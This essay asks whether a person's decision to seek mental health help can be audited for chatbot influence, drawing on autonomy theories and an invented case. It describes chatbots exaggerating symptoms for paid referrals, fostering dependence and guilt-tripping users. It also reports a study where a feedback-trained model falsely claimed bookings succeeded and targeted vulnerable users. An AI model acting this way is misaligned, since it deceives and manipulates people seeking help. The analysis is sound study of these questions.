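# Can a decision to seek help be audited for AI influence? Methods for judging whether the choice was the person's own

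## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A decision to seek help is a person's choice to turn to someone or something for assistance, such as a therapist, a doctor, a friend or an AI system. Many of these decisions now follow a conversation with a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had done so. When one of these people then books a therapist, or decides against it and keeps talking to the chatbot, someone may later want to know whether the decision was the person's own or the chatbot induced it.

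Auditing a decision to seek help means examining it against a stated standard, using evidence that another examiner could check. A woman who wonders whether the decision was really hers can audit it only once she has settled what would show that it wasn't. Most candidates for the standard come from philosophical work on autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Philosophers disagree about what this requires.

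### Dana

An invented case helps distinguish the possibilities. Dana sleeps badly, feels low, and starts typing about it to a chatbot in the evenings. After three weeks, she decides whether to seek help. Those three weeks can go in different ways.

In version 1, the chatbot gives her accurate information about poor sleep and low mood and suggests that she see a therapist. She books an appointment.

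In version 2, the chatbot exaggerates Dana's symptoms and keeps bringing up one clinic. The clinic pays for referrals, but nobody tells her. She books an appointment there.

In version 3, the chatbot plays down human help by telling her that waiting lists are long, therapists vary a lot, and friends get tired of listening. She books nothing and opens the chatbot every night instead. This is also a decision to seek help, but from the chatbot.

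The honest suggestion in version 1 is common. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience chatbot refusals in conversations about mental health, notes that many refusals end with a generic recommendation to see a professional. In a survey of 1,011 adults who had lived through a mental health or substance use crisis, 34% of those who had used a chatbot during the crisis said it encouraged them to get professional help (ConsumerAffairs, *41% of Gen Z turn to AI chatbots for support*). A treatment provider ran that survey, so the number deserves some caution. Cases similar to version 3 also occur. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research in which some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said they used it in place of real-world social contact.

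Version 2 is further from known practice. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. But *Már abba is beleszól a ChatGPT, melyik magánklinikát válasszuk* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság on how private clinics compete for patients, notes that ChatGPT places no ads beside personal health conversations. Clinics there have an incentive to get AI systems to cite their web pages without payment, ideally while a patient is still asking why her knee hurts and has not begun to compare doctors. Paid steering of patients is a familiar worry elsewhere in medicine. The National Law Review's *OIG Raises Anti-Kickback Concerns About Subscription-Based Referral Management Platforms* (2026) describes a US health inspector general's objection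 to software that gave home health agencies an advantage in winning hospital referrals if they paid a subscription.

### Three questions about one decision

Influence is anything outside the person that contributes to a decision, such as a leaflet or a sister, and the word implies no blame. The chatbot influences Dana in all three versions, at least in the sense that what it tells her enters into her thinking. People who find this troubling tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the AI made a difference, whether its influence was of an objectionable kind, and whether Dana endorses the decision.

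Whether the AI made a difference is a causal question, and answering it means comparing what happened with a baseline, the imagined situation without the influence. There is usually more than one possible baseline. Without any chatbot, Dana might have gone on sleeping badly for a year. With a search engine instead, she might have found the same therapist on the same evening. If the chatbot in version 2 had been honest, she might still have booked, but at another clinic. In that case, the deceit determined where she sought help but didn't affect whether she sought it.

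The measured effect of an AI on a choice depends on what it is compared with. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the products as sponsored. When the chatbot promoted these products, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% when they were placed in search results. The chatbot's promotion therefore added about 39 percentage points compared with search placement, and about 41 compared with a blind pick, which would land on a sponsored book about one time in five. Search placement added only about 2 points over a blind pick. Most participants did not notice any steering. People probably choose a book less carefully than a clinic, so the figures may not apply to someone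 like Dana, but an audit of her decision would still need to state what it is being compared with.

Whether the influence was objectionable depends on how it worked. Rational persuasion influences a person by giving her reasons she can assess, and version 1 comes close to it. Manipulation is usually understood as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that wrongs its target, though the definition is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of everyday tactics that people call manipulative. One is to exaggerate the advantages of the option the influencer prefers and understate those of the alternative, which describes much of versions 2 and 3. Another is to make someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the influencer's advice, as a chatbot would if it kept telling Dana she was in no state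 to choose a therapist.

The wording of a message may not be enough to tell version 1 from version 2, since "It might help to talk to someone, and there is a clinic near you" could appear in both. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that similar interventions can differ morally depending on whose interests they serve, what the user understands, and whether they leave her able to choose for herself. According to the paper, current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish beneficial support and legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

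Whether Dana stands behind the decision depends on her attitude to it. She would normally answer this by introspection, which means examining her own mind to find out what she thinks, wants or was moved by. Her answer can change when she learns something new, such as the existence of a referral fee. The influence under examination may also have produced her answer, which is a standard objection to treating a person's endorsement as proof of her autonomy.

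Almost any combination of answers is possible. Suppose that in version 2 Dana had already booked at that clinic before the chatbot first mentioned it. The exaggeration was still dishonest, but it didn't change her decision. Or suppose the exaggeration did persuade her, and the therapist turns out to be good. A year later Dana hears about the fee and is furious with the company, but she is still glad she went. In version 1, the accurate information might persuade her to go, but after two sessions she might feel that she never wanted therapy and let herself be talked into it.

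Version 3 is the hardest to judge because Dana may be content. She likes the chatbot, it is there every night, and if asked, she says she prefers it. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that in such cases the harm lies in the pattern across many exchanges, though each message can be warm and appropriate on its own. The risks it lists include decisions shifting from the user to the system, and the system shaping decisions without the user's awareness. If either happened to Dana, her contentment is real but doesn't answer two of the three questions.

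Researchers who rate real conversations need similar distinctions. The rating rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, distinguish users who merely follow the AI's suggestions from users whose autonomy the AI compromised. They also distinguish regretting an action from regretting one that the AI brought about, and they exclude actions the user took before the conversation began. A user who weighs the AI's input against her own judgement and chooses badly still counts as having chosen autonomously.

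### Why influence alone cannot be the defect

Hardly any decision to seek help would pass a simpler standard, under which Dana's decision was her own only if nobody prompted it. In *Seeking help from a mental health professional*, Vogel, Wade and colleagues (2007) found that among participants who had sought psychological help, about 75% had someone recommend it to them and about 94% knew someone who had sought it. These figures give an idea of how many decisions the simpler standard would exclude, but they don't establish that the recommendations caused anyone to seek help, since people who are visibly unwell probably hear more recommendations and also have more reason to go.

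In interviews for *Barriers and facilitators for treatment-seeking in adults*, a study of people with depressive or anxiety disorders, one man said his wife had made the doctor's appointment for both of them. Another man, aged 35, said he would probably have put it off again and "really needed others to finally take the step". Most of the men in *Men's Help-Seeking for Distress* who had sought formal help also credited a partner, parent or close friend. It would be strange to conclude that the 35-year-old's decision was not his own because he needed other people to help him make it.

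Allowing only influence that consists of pure argument doesn't work either, because it would rule out the wife who books the appointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives several examples of non-rational influence that seem innocent, among them graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with whoever is asking what they prefer. They cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the odds are identical. If they are right, Dana never had wishes free of all influence that could serve as a standard for judging the actual ones.

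### What a system can gain by changing the request

The worried wife presumably wants her husband to get better. A chatbot's training may reward something else, which could matter for a person asking it for help. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky considers a hypothetical advanced AI successfully built to take instructions from users. He argues that, unless its makers specifically prevent it, such a system will predict more success if its users give it easier instructions, and so will have an incentive to get them to do that.

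Suppose the system chooses a policy π, its rule for what to say and do, to maximise the probability that it fulfils the user's request r. If r is fixed, the only way to raise that probability is to get better at the task. But in a long conversation the request depends partly on what the system has already told the user, so r becomes r(π). The system can then raise its score either by doing a hard task better or by leading the user to ask for an easier one, and nothing in the objective favours doing the harder task. In her first week Dana might ask for an affordable therapist with evening appointments, which the chatbot may fail to find. By the third week of version 3 she asks it to keep her company until she falls asleep, which it can always do.

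*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" for the general pattern in which a system shapes a user's wishes toward its own ends and then appears to serve those wishes.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports something like this in a small language model. The researchers trained the model repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users tended to rate it down for admitting the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, modelled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify them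 from cues about their character and to behave properly with almost everyone else. The researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable, and the model is old, so these results are not evidence about any chatbot now on sale. They do make it credible that version 3 could arise without anyone at the company intending it.

### Who could look, and at what

Only Dana knows what she was already considering, what her sister said on the phone, and how the conversations felt. She can also reread the conversations. But she is less likely to notice influence that did not seem to come from outside. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, describes hidden influence as the kind that people experience as their own motivation, and asking Dana what moved her will not easily reveal it.

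A clinician who assesses her can compare her actual symptoms with what the chatbot told her about them, and so is well placed to catch the exaggeration in version 2. But the first clinician she meets in that version works for the clinic that paid for her, and in version 3 she may never meet a clinician.

The developer can hold the most evidence. An article in Daily Maverick imagines a chatbot that notices a user's poor sleep, recommends a new medicine and offers to schedule an appointment for the next day, and it warns that a message personalised like this leaves no trace. That is roughly true for outside watchdogs, but the company running the chatbot can keep the conversation, its instructions to the system, its contracts with clinics, its training methods and many other users' conversations for comparison. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists measures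 that would make these records usable in an audit: logging interactions where a risk of manipulation may arise, writing down criteria that separate legitimate influence from manipulation in that context, and monitoring interactions against those criteria. The logs will not contain the sister's phone call, and a developer auditing version 2 would have a conflict of interest because it would be investigating a source of its own revenue.

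A court can order the company to hand over its logs and the referral contract, and can question everyone under oath, but only after someone sues. According to Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), the parties settled five US lawsuits in January 2026 in which families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to a teenager's suicide or severe mental health crisis. No judge or jury therefore had to decide what the chatbots had caused.

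## When a decision counts as a person's own

An auditor who had every log, contract and witness statement would still need to know what would make Dana's decision her own. Philosophers have worked on the general question since the early 1970s. Their early answers depended only on what the person thinks of a desire, regardless of where it came from.

### Endorsing a desire

Dana wants to see a therapist. She may also have a desire about that desire, such as wanting it to win out over her urge to stay at home, or wanting to be rid of it. Harry Frankfurt based an account of autonomy on such higher-order desires, and *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) calls it the most influential account of what makes a desire someone's own. On his view, Dana's desire to see a therapist is her own if she wants it to lead her to act and has no still higher-order desire that opposes this. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy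 and adaptive preferences*, quotes a similar definition from Gerald Dworkin, for whom autonomy is a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

Accounts like these are called structural because they depend only on how a person's attitudes fit together at the time. An auditor could collect most of the evidence by asking Dana whether she wants to go, and whether she is comfortable with wanting it or feels compelled by it.

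In version 1, where the chatbot gave her accurate information, Dana would probably say she is comfortable. She would say the same in version 2, because she doesn't know that the chatbot exaggerated her symptoms or that the clinic paid for the referral, and she is relieved to be doing something at last. In version 3, she also passes if she happily talks to the chatbot every night. She fails only if she opens it every night and wishes she didn't. That difference matters, but the test doesn't distinguish the honest chatbot from the lying one.

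Endorsement can also come from a bad source. Colburn retells Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong higher-order desire not to have such disobedient desires. Dworkin's account favours the higher-order desire, but many people would say that her desire not to wash up is more authentic. Something similar could happen in version 3 if Dana still wanted to ring her friends but now disapproved of wanting to, because the chatbot had so often told her that friends get tired of listening.

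### Two identical minds

The best-known argument against structural accounts is a thought experiment that Alfred Mele used in 1995 and *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) summarises. Two women have exactly the same beliefs, desires, values and powers of self-control. One acquired them by growing up in the ordinary way. A neurologist or a team of brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Most people want to say that only the first woman is autonomous. Structural accounts can't support this judgement, because the two women are alike in every respect that these accounts treat as relevant. To tell them apart, we have to look at how each woman acquired these traits, and accounts that do this are called historical.

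The twins would give the same answers in any interview, however long and skilful. If whether a decision is a person's own depends on how she came to it, an auditor who can only talk to Dana may lack the evidence needed to decide the case.

Defenders of structural accounts have several replies. Frankfurt's is to accept that a desire's origin is irrelevant. Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) quotes a passage on moral responsibility in which Frankfurt writes that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". This is less strange than it sounds, since nobody chooses her upbringing, and we don't usually think less of a decision because the person who made it learned good sense from her mother.

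Others look for some damage in the twin whose values were implanted. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, notes that many compatibilists (philosophers who think free action is possible even if prior causes determine everything we do) explain our reaction to brainwashing this way. David Shoemaker, for instance, suggests that victims of mind control cannot examine or alter the values they now act on. Weimer answers that the manipulator doesn't need to disable anything. He can make the new values so central that the victim judges the rest of her life by them and seldom thinks to judge the values themselves. She may then be as capable of self-criticism as anyone else.

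Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, offers a more promising reply. His example is Larry, who goes to a stage hypnotist about his fear of clowns and comes away with a few implanted attitudes that make him rob a bank the next day. Larry wants to rob the bank and wants to have that desire. But even a narrator who knew everything in Larry's mind could not tell an intelligible story about why a man like him would do it. Matheson concludes, without appealing to Larry's history, that the implanted attitudes aren't Larry's because they don't cohere with the rest of his psychology.

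I don't think this would help much with a chatbot.

A system that talks to someone for three weeks can draw on worries she already has, and a narrator could easily explain why a tired, worried woman books an appointment at a clinic she keeps hearing about. Matheson himself sets aside manipulation that exploits what is already in a person's mind. Manipulation can also produce coherence. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman points out that brainwashers could give someone a whole, coherent life on terms they set.

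### Christman's conditions and the acceptance test

John Christman's 1991 paper contains the historical account that is most useful for an audit. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reproduces its conditions. A person P is autonomous relative to a desire D if:

1. P did not resist D's development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted it if P had attended to it.
2. This lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
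3. The self-reflection in condition 1 is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Most cases depend on the second half of condition 1, because people rarely watch their own desires develop. Dana read every message in version 2, but she didn't attend to the process, since she didn't know about the exaggeration or the fee. So the auditor has to ask what she would have done if she had known.

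The acceptance test adapts these conditions to a past decision. The question is whether Dana would accept how her decision came about if she saw the process clearly. "How it came about" corresponds to the development of the desire in condition 1. "Saw clearly" means that nothing blocks her reflection and she isn't fooling herself, as conditions 2 and 3 require. The difference test, by contrast, is about whether she would have decided otherwise without the AI's influence.

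Christman's condition concerns whether Dana would have resisted while the desire was forming. The adaptation uses Dana's later judgment instead, because an auditor can only ask afterward. By then, those three weeks may have changed how Dana thinks.

Neither Christman nor the acceptance test lists forbidden methods. Christman says that for any method that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. Suppose Dana tells the chatbot in her first week that she always avoids appointments, and asks it to nag her until she books one. The nagging would look like pressure to anyone who started reading the conversation in the second week, but Dana would accept it.

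To apply the test, an auditor needs an accurate account of the process and evidence, preferably from her past behaviour, of how Dana regards such processes. If she once left a garage because the mechanic earned commission on parts, she would probably have resisted the steering in version 2. She would have little to resist in version 1. The answer for version 3 depends on details such as whether the chatbot's remarks about waiting lists were true and whether she would mind learning that the company earns more when she stays.

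Condition 2 should not be read too strictly. Poor sleep and low mood make reflection harder, but if that were enough to fail the condition, hardly anyone with depression could autonomously seek treatment for it. In later work, Christman gives examples of what he means, such as drugs that prevent settled concentration and intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives. Three weeks of bad sleep would not normally have such an effect.

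### Problems with asking what she would accept

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant and accidental factors could affect the imagined situation. Dana might not mind the referral fee if she learned about it after a good night's sleep, but leave angrily if she learned about it after an argument with her landlord. The test therefore has no answer until someone specifies the circumstances in which she finds out, and the answer may depend on which circumstances they choose.

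In the same footnote, he mentions a second problem, which is that a person's attitude to a result can differ from her attitude to the process that led to it. For example, he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught him. If Dana says she is furious about the fee and glad she went, it isn't obvious whether she has accepted how her decision came about.

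Christman later settled this in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* by asking whether the person would feel alienated from the trait or desire if she considered it knowing how it developed. To be alienated from it, she must want to reject it and resist its effects, and it must feel like an outside force. His example is a woman devoted to revolutionary activities who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disavow the devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. The piano player passes this test, since he resents the teacher but does not reject playing the piano. On this version, the Dana who is furious about the fee and glad she went also passes.

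Critics think this test counts too many decisions as a person's own. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) argues that Christman wavers over whether any alienation undermines autonomy or only deep alienation does. If only deep alienation counts, a person lacks autonomy only when she is so divided that she can barely present a settled self to others. Someone who feels vaguely uneasy about her therapy would easily count as autonomous. Quante prefers to treat autonomy as a default that people can challenge. An auditor would then presume that Dana's decision was her own until there was a specific reason to doubt it. A secret payment would be such a reason, but a chatbot's suggestion of therapy would not.

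How a person would respond to her history depends on her present mind, and the twins have the same present mind, so Weimer expects it to be hard to tell them apart using the later version. The twins would hear different stories about themselves, and the one whose values were implanted might recoil from hers. But a thorough manipulator could also implant an indifference to where one's values came from. Both twins would then be indifferent, and both would pass.

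Christman made a similar point in 1991 about a test proposed by Robert Young. Under Young's test, people are autonomous if they still identify with their desires, or can get free of them, after becoming aware of how their upbringing shaped them. Christman objected that strong enough conditioning would make people identify with their desires even then. A chatbot's influence is much weaker than brainwashing, but it could have a little of the same effect. If a chatbot told Dana for three weeks that it understands her better than any person could, she might learn about its methods and still say it was only looking after her.

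### Attitudes a person cannot shed

Even a faultless history doesn't guarantee that a desire is still the person's own. In Mele's example, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. After becoming addicted, she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and rationally judges that she should get rid of her desire for the drug, but she can't. Although she brought the desire about on purpose and never resisted its development, Mele says she no longer governs herself with respect to it.

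He therefore proposed a further requirement. A person autonomously possesses a desire over some period only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge that she ought to. The second option allows for people, such as devoted parents, with commitments they could not give up and would not want to.

A single booking raises this problem only slightly, because Dana can cancel. In version 3 she renews her decision every night. She might choose the chatbot in her first week with all the relevant information and accept that choice completely, yet find six months later that she wants to stop and can't. In research cited by Buijsman and colleagues, some Replika users reported being unable to go for a walk without their chatbot. An auditor would therefore have to check whether Dana had tried to stop and what happened on evenings when the service was down.

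Mele's full theory combines this point with one about origins. According to Weimer, Mele counts a person as compelled to have an attitude if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities include rationally assessing and revising her values. "Practically unable" means that she can't voluntarily bring about the conditions under which she could shed the attitude, and that those conditions aren't going to arise by themselves.

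In version 1, the honest chatbot does not bypass Dana's capacities. The lying chatbot in version 2 may not either, because she weighed its false information in the ordinary way and could drop her plan within a minute of learning the truth. This condition was designed for implanted values, so it can miss a plain lie. In version 3, Dana may be unable to stop, but it is debatable whether warm conversation every night bypasses her capacities or merely appeals to them.

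Mele's recent work on moral responsibility suggests how much history an auditor has to reconstruct. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for her first action, though she has no past. Mele therefore requires only that a person lack a certain kind of history. In his central case, manipulators take someone who worked hard to become kind and overnight give them the values of a ruthless killer. If autonomy works the same way, an auditor only needs to look for a disqualifying episode, and doesn't need to show that all of Dana's values have a respectable origin, which nobody could do. Nothing in her three weeks comes close to Mele's example, so the hard part is deciding which milder episodes disqualify.

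### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn argues that influence undermines autonomy when it has to be hidden to work. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge her aims valuable if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be independent, meaning free of factors that make it doubtful that she is the one deciding.

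Covert influence violates independence. In general, influence is covert if a person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Colburn uses a stricter definition, in which the true explanation of a person's commitment is covert only if it would stop being the explanation once she knew about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it because it tastes good. If the management tells them about the frames, some may still want ice cream, but they will want it for another reason or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Being unaware of an explanation isn't enough to make it covert. Most people never think about why they get hungry at noon, but they would still get hungry for the same reason if they found out.

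This separates two things the chatbot did in version 2. The exaggeration had to stay hidden, since Dana could not have kept believing on the chatbot's word that her symptoms were severe if she had known it made this up. The fee may not have needed to stay hidden. If she chose the clinic because it is ten minutes from her flat and open in the evening, she could have learned about the payment and still chosen it for the same reasons. To find out, an auditor would compare Dana's explanation of her choice with the one the records support, and then ask whether the second explanation could still have been true if she had known it.

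Colburn developed this account to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to the options they have. In the standard example, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He can't believe this while knowing that he believes it only because the grapes are out of reach. Someone who sees that an option is closed can instead deliberately cultivate a taste for something else. Colburn follows Jon Elster in calling this character planning, and thinks it can support autonomy.

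Version 3 could be either. Dana might say that she would like a therapist, but the wait is four months, so she is making the most of the chatbot until then. Or she might say that she was never the sort of person who talks to strangers, even though she had been looking up therapists' names before the chatbot mentioned waiting lists. The second answer sounds like the fox. But Dana could have reached it without an AI, if she had phoned and learned of a real waiting list. Her preference would then lack independence, and an audit for AI influence would rightly find nothing.

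### Depending on other people

Relational accounts hold that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships, so depending on others can support it. On this view, Dana is no less autonomous if her sister drives her to her first appointment. Xu and colleagues draw on this tradition when they reject the idea that the user is a self-sufficient and self-transparent agent. They cite Eva Kittay's observation that every person has depended, or will depend, on the sustained labour of others.

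Some dependence makes people less able to run their own lives. Xu and colleagues call it "pathogenic vulnerability" when a response meant to help someone leaves her more exposed, such as when a system relieves loneliness but displaces the relationships that would have ended it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a chatbot doesn't replicate the therapeutic relationship. A patient depends on her therapist too, but the therapist has a duty to help her recover her autonomy, while a chatbot offers company at any hour and leaves her to manage by herself.

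An auditor would therefore look at the rest of Dana's life, including whom she talked to in the month before the decision, whom she talks to now, and whether she makes other decisions by herself or brings those to the chatbot too. In versions 1 and 2, the chatbot led her to another person who could help, though the lie in version 2 may make her slower to trust the next person who offers advice. Version 3 is the worst on this account, even if every sentence the chatbot wrote was true.

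Feeling free doesn't settle whether a decision was the person's own. *AI-Mediated Self* (Mun et al., 2026), a review of human-computer interaction research, distinguishes perceived autonomy, the sense of being free, from material autonomy, which is real authority over a decision and the practical ability to use it. One concern it reports from the literature is that AI systems can create an illusion of freedom while subtly predetermining people's choices.

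Relational accounts risk paternalism. If an auditor can declare a contented woman's decision not her own because she sees fewer friends than she used to, the auditor has replaced her idea of a good life with their own. Xu and colleagues raise a similar objection, that labelling people as vulnerable licenses others to override what those people say they need. It seems safer to treat Dana's shrinking circle of friends only as a reason to look more closely.

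Buijsman and colleagues narrow the question to autonomy within a particular domain. A programmer who can no longer write code without an AI assistant has lost some autonomy in that task, but this may not matter if she produces better programs and still decides what to build. They distinguish competence, the ability to make informed judgements within the domain, from authenticity, which concerns whether one's values there are one's own. They don't settle what makes a change of values authentic, but they propose that the person must at least be able, in principle, to become aware of the change, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is.

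Buijsman and colleagues focus on skilled decisions such as diagnosis, but the distinction also applies to a decision about one's own health. Version 2 mainly damages Dana's competence. She still wants to sleep and feel better, but nothing warns her that the chatbot's description of her symptoms is unreliable. A correct assessment would largely repair the damage. In version 3 her values may have shifted, for example from wanting people around her to wanting never to be a burden. Buijsman and colleagues consider such changes harder to detect and much harder to undo, because the person ends up with competing sets of values and no easy way to tell which are hers. An auditor could look for the shift by comparing what Dana wrote in her first week with what she writes now and showing her both.

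### Telling Dana everything and asking again

The acceptance test describes a hypothetical situation, but an auditor can try to create it by telling Dana everything known about how her decision arose, waiting, and asking her again.

Research on nudges offers some guidance. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without forbidding anything, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, argues that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges typically work better when people don't notice them. People buying a new car, for example, often add an expensive radio that they would never buy separately the next day. If someone points this out, they try to correct themselves. Bovens takes this to show that they were acting on a rule they can't identify with.

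What people need to be told depends on the purpose of the disclosure. Bovens distinguishes announcing that nudges are in use from disclosing the particular nudge a person is facing. A line in the terms of service saying that the company "may receive referral fees" would be the general kind. For disclosure meant to counter manipulation, Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, suggests that people need to know at least that there is an attempt to influence them and what its purpose is. Dana would need to know that the clinic paid for her referral and which of her symptoms the chatbot exaggerated.

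Disclosure changes people's choices less often than Bovens's remark suggests. Michaelsen reviewed the experiments, most of which tested defaults, or options that someone has selected in advance. Among the experiments with real stakes, only one found that disclosure weakened the default. In that experiment, the share of participants who donated part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. Most of the others found no significant change, and in a few, disclosure made people more likely to accept the default.

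These results have several possible explanations. Some participants may have had good reasons for the choice anyway. Many didn't understand the disclosure, and in several studies only about half or fewer answered simple questions about it correctly. In other studies the disclosure itself influenced participants, and one statement on its own affected behaviour nominally more than the default it was supposed to reveal.

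This limits what a "yes" from Dana can prove. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often people say yes when the decision was their own than when it was induced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of 100 people whose decision was their own would stand by it after disclosure, as would 85 of 100 whose decision was induced. If the auditor began by thinking both equally likely, a yes would raise the probability that the decision was Dana's own from 50% to about 53%. A no would be more informative, because few people in either group say no, and would lower the probability to 25%.

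Colburn's argument raises a problem that better numbers wouldn't solve. Once Dana knows about the exaggeration, it can no longer explain her wish to see a therapist. If she still wants to go, she has other reasons, and she may have found them only after the disclosure. Saying yes now is therefore good evidence about her current decision but weak evidence about the earlier one. *Knowledge Isn't Power* takes the stricter view that no amount of information makes something consent if the decision was never the person's to begin with. That seems right about the original booking, but Dana can still make a new decision today. If she understands what happened and wants to keep the appointment, nobody has grounds to cancel it for her.

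A no can also be misleading, because she may be rejecting the company, as the piano player rejects his teacher, or reacting to the tone in which someone broke the news. It helps to ask separately whether she accepts what the chatbot did and whether she still wants the therapy. She should also answer on more than one day, since Christman's most recent conditions, which Quante quotes, require reflection "over a variety of conditions". The person asking should first check that she has understood, and shouldn't work for the clinic or the chatbot's developer.

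Asking someone whether a decision was really her own can itself do harm. Christman describes someone who announces over breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of her relationship. Her partner is shaken, even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever. In version 1, a woman who has only just brought herself to book an appointment might lose her nerve if an auditor keeps asking whether she really meant to.

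Passing a disclosure test also doesn't make the influence acceptable. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that nudges can be objectionable even when they satisfy the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which roughly requires that those in charge be willing to defend a policy in public. And if the influence wasn't transparent, that doesn't show Dana was helpless, since De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge that isn't transparent to them.

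For version 3, what Dana says may not be enough to judge by. Bovens suggests testing the fox by lowering the vine. If the fox starts eating grapes again after a few low-hanging bunches, his change of taste was too short-lived to count as genuine. An auditor could test Dana in a similar way by finding her a therapist she can afford who has a free hour next Tuesday evening. If she goes, and keeps going, her preference for the chatbot probably reflected what she thought she could get. If she turns down a real appointment several times, knowing what the chatbot told her and why, the auditor has much better reason to believe that she prefers the chatbot, though her refusals would not show how she came to prefer it.

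## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Asking Dana may not settle the matter, so an auditor can also examine what the chatbot did to judge whether it persuaded or manipulated her. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, which lead to different conclusions about her three versions.

Most accounts of manipulation leave open whether a manipulative act was wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Most people would forgive the friend, but they would probably have preferred that he find another way.

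### Going around her reasoning

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest case is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, such as the hidden ice cream frames in Crisp's cinema. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well, and few other things fit the definition. None of the ten everyday tactics in the encyclopedia's opening list completely bypasses the victim's thinking. Nothing in Dana's three weeks does either, since she reads the messages and thinks about them, even the false ones.

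A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, so it has the same problem as the rule that only pure argument is acceptable. Under this definition, Dana's sister would be manipulating her if she appealed to her feelings by saying "you'd make me see someone if I were this miserable".

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. They count influence as covert if the person did not notice it and could not easily have done so, a less strict definition than Colburn's. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. Lying is one kind of manipulation under this definition, as when someone gets a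 partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from the partner's mother.

Version 2 fits well, since the chatbot hid both the exaggeration and the referral fee. In version 1 there was nothing to hide.

The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. Suppose that in version 3, Dana says she is going to ring her sister, and the chatbot answers that it had been looking forward to their evening together. Dana knows what it is doing, feels bad and stays. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide a strategy, and add that someone who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other. This is only partly convincing. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything, and the nagging works because the parent notices it. Someone who recognizes a guilt trip may also still feel guilty.

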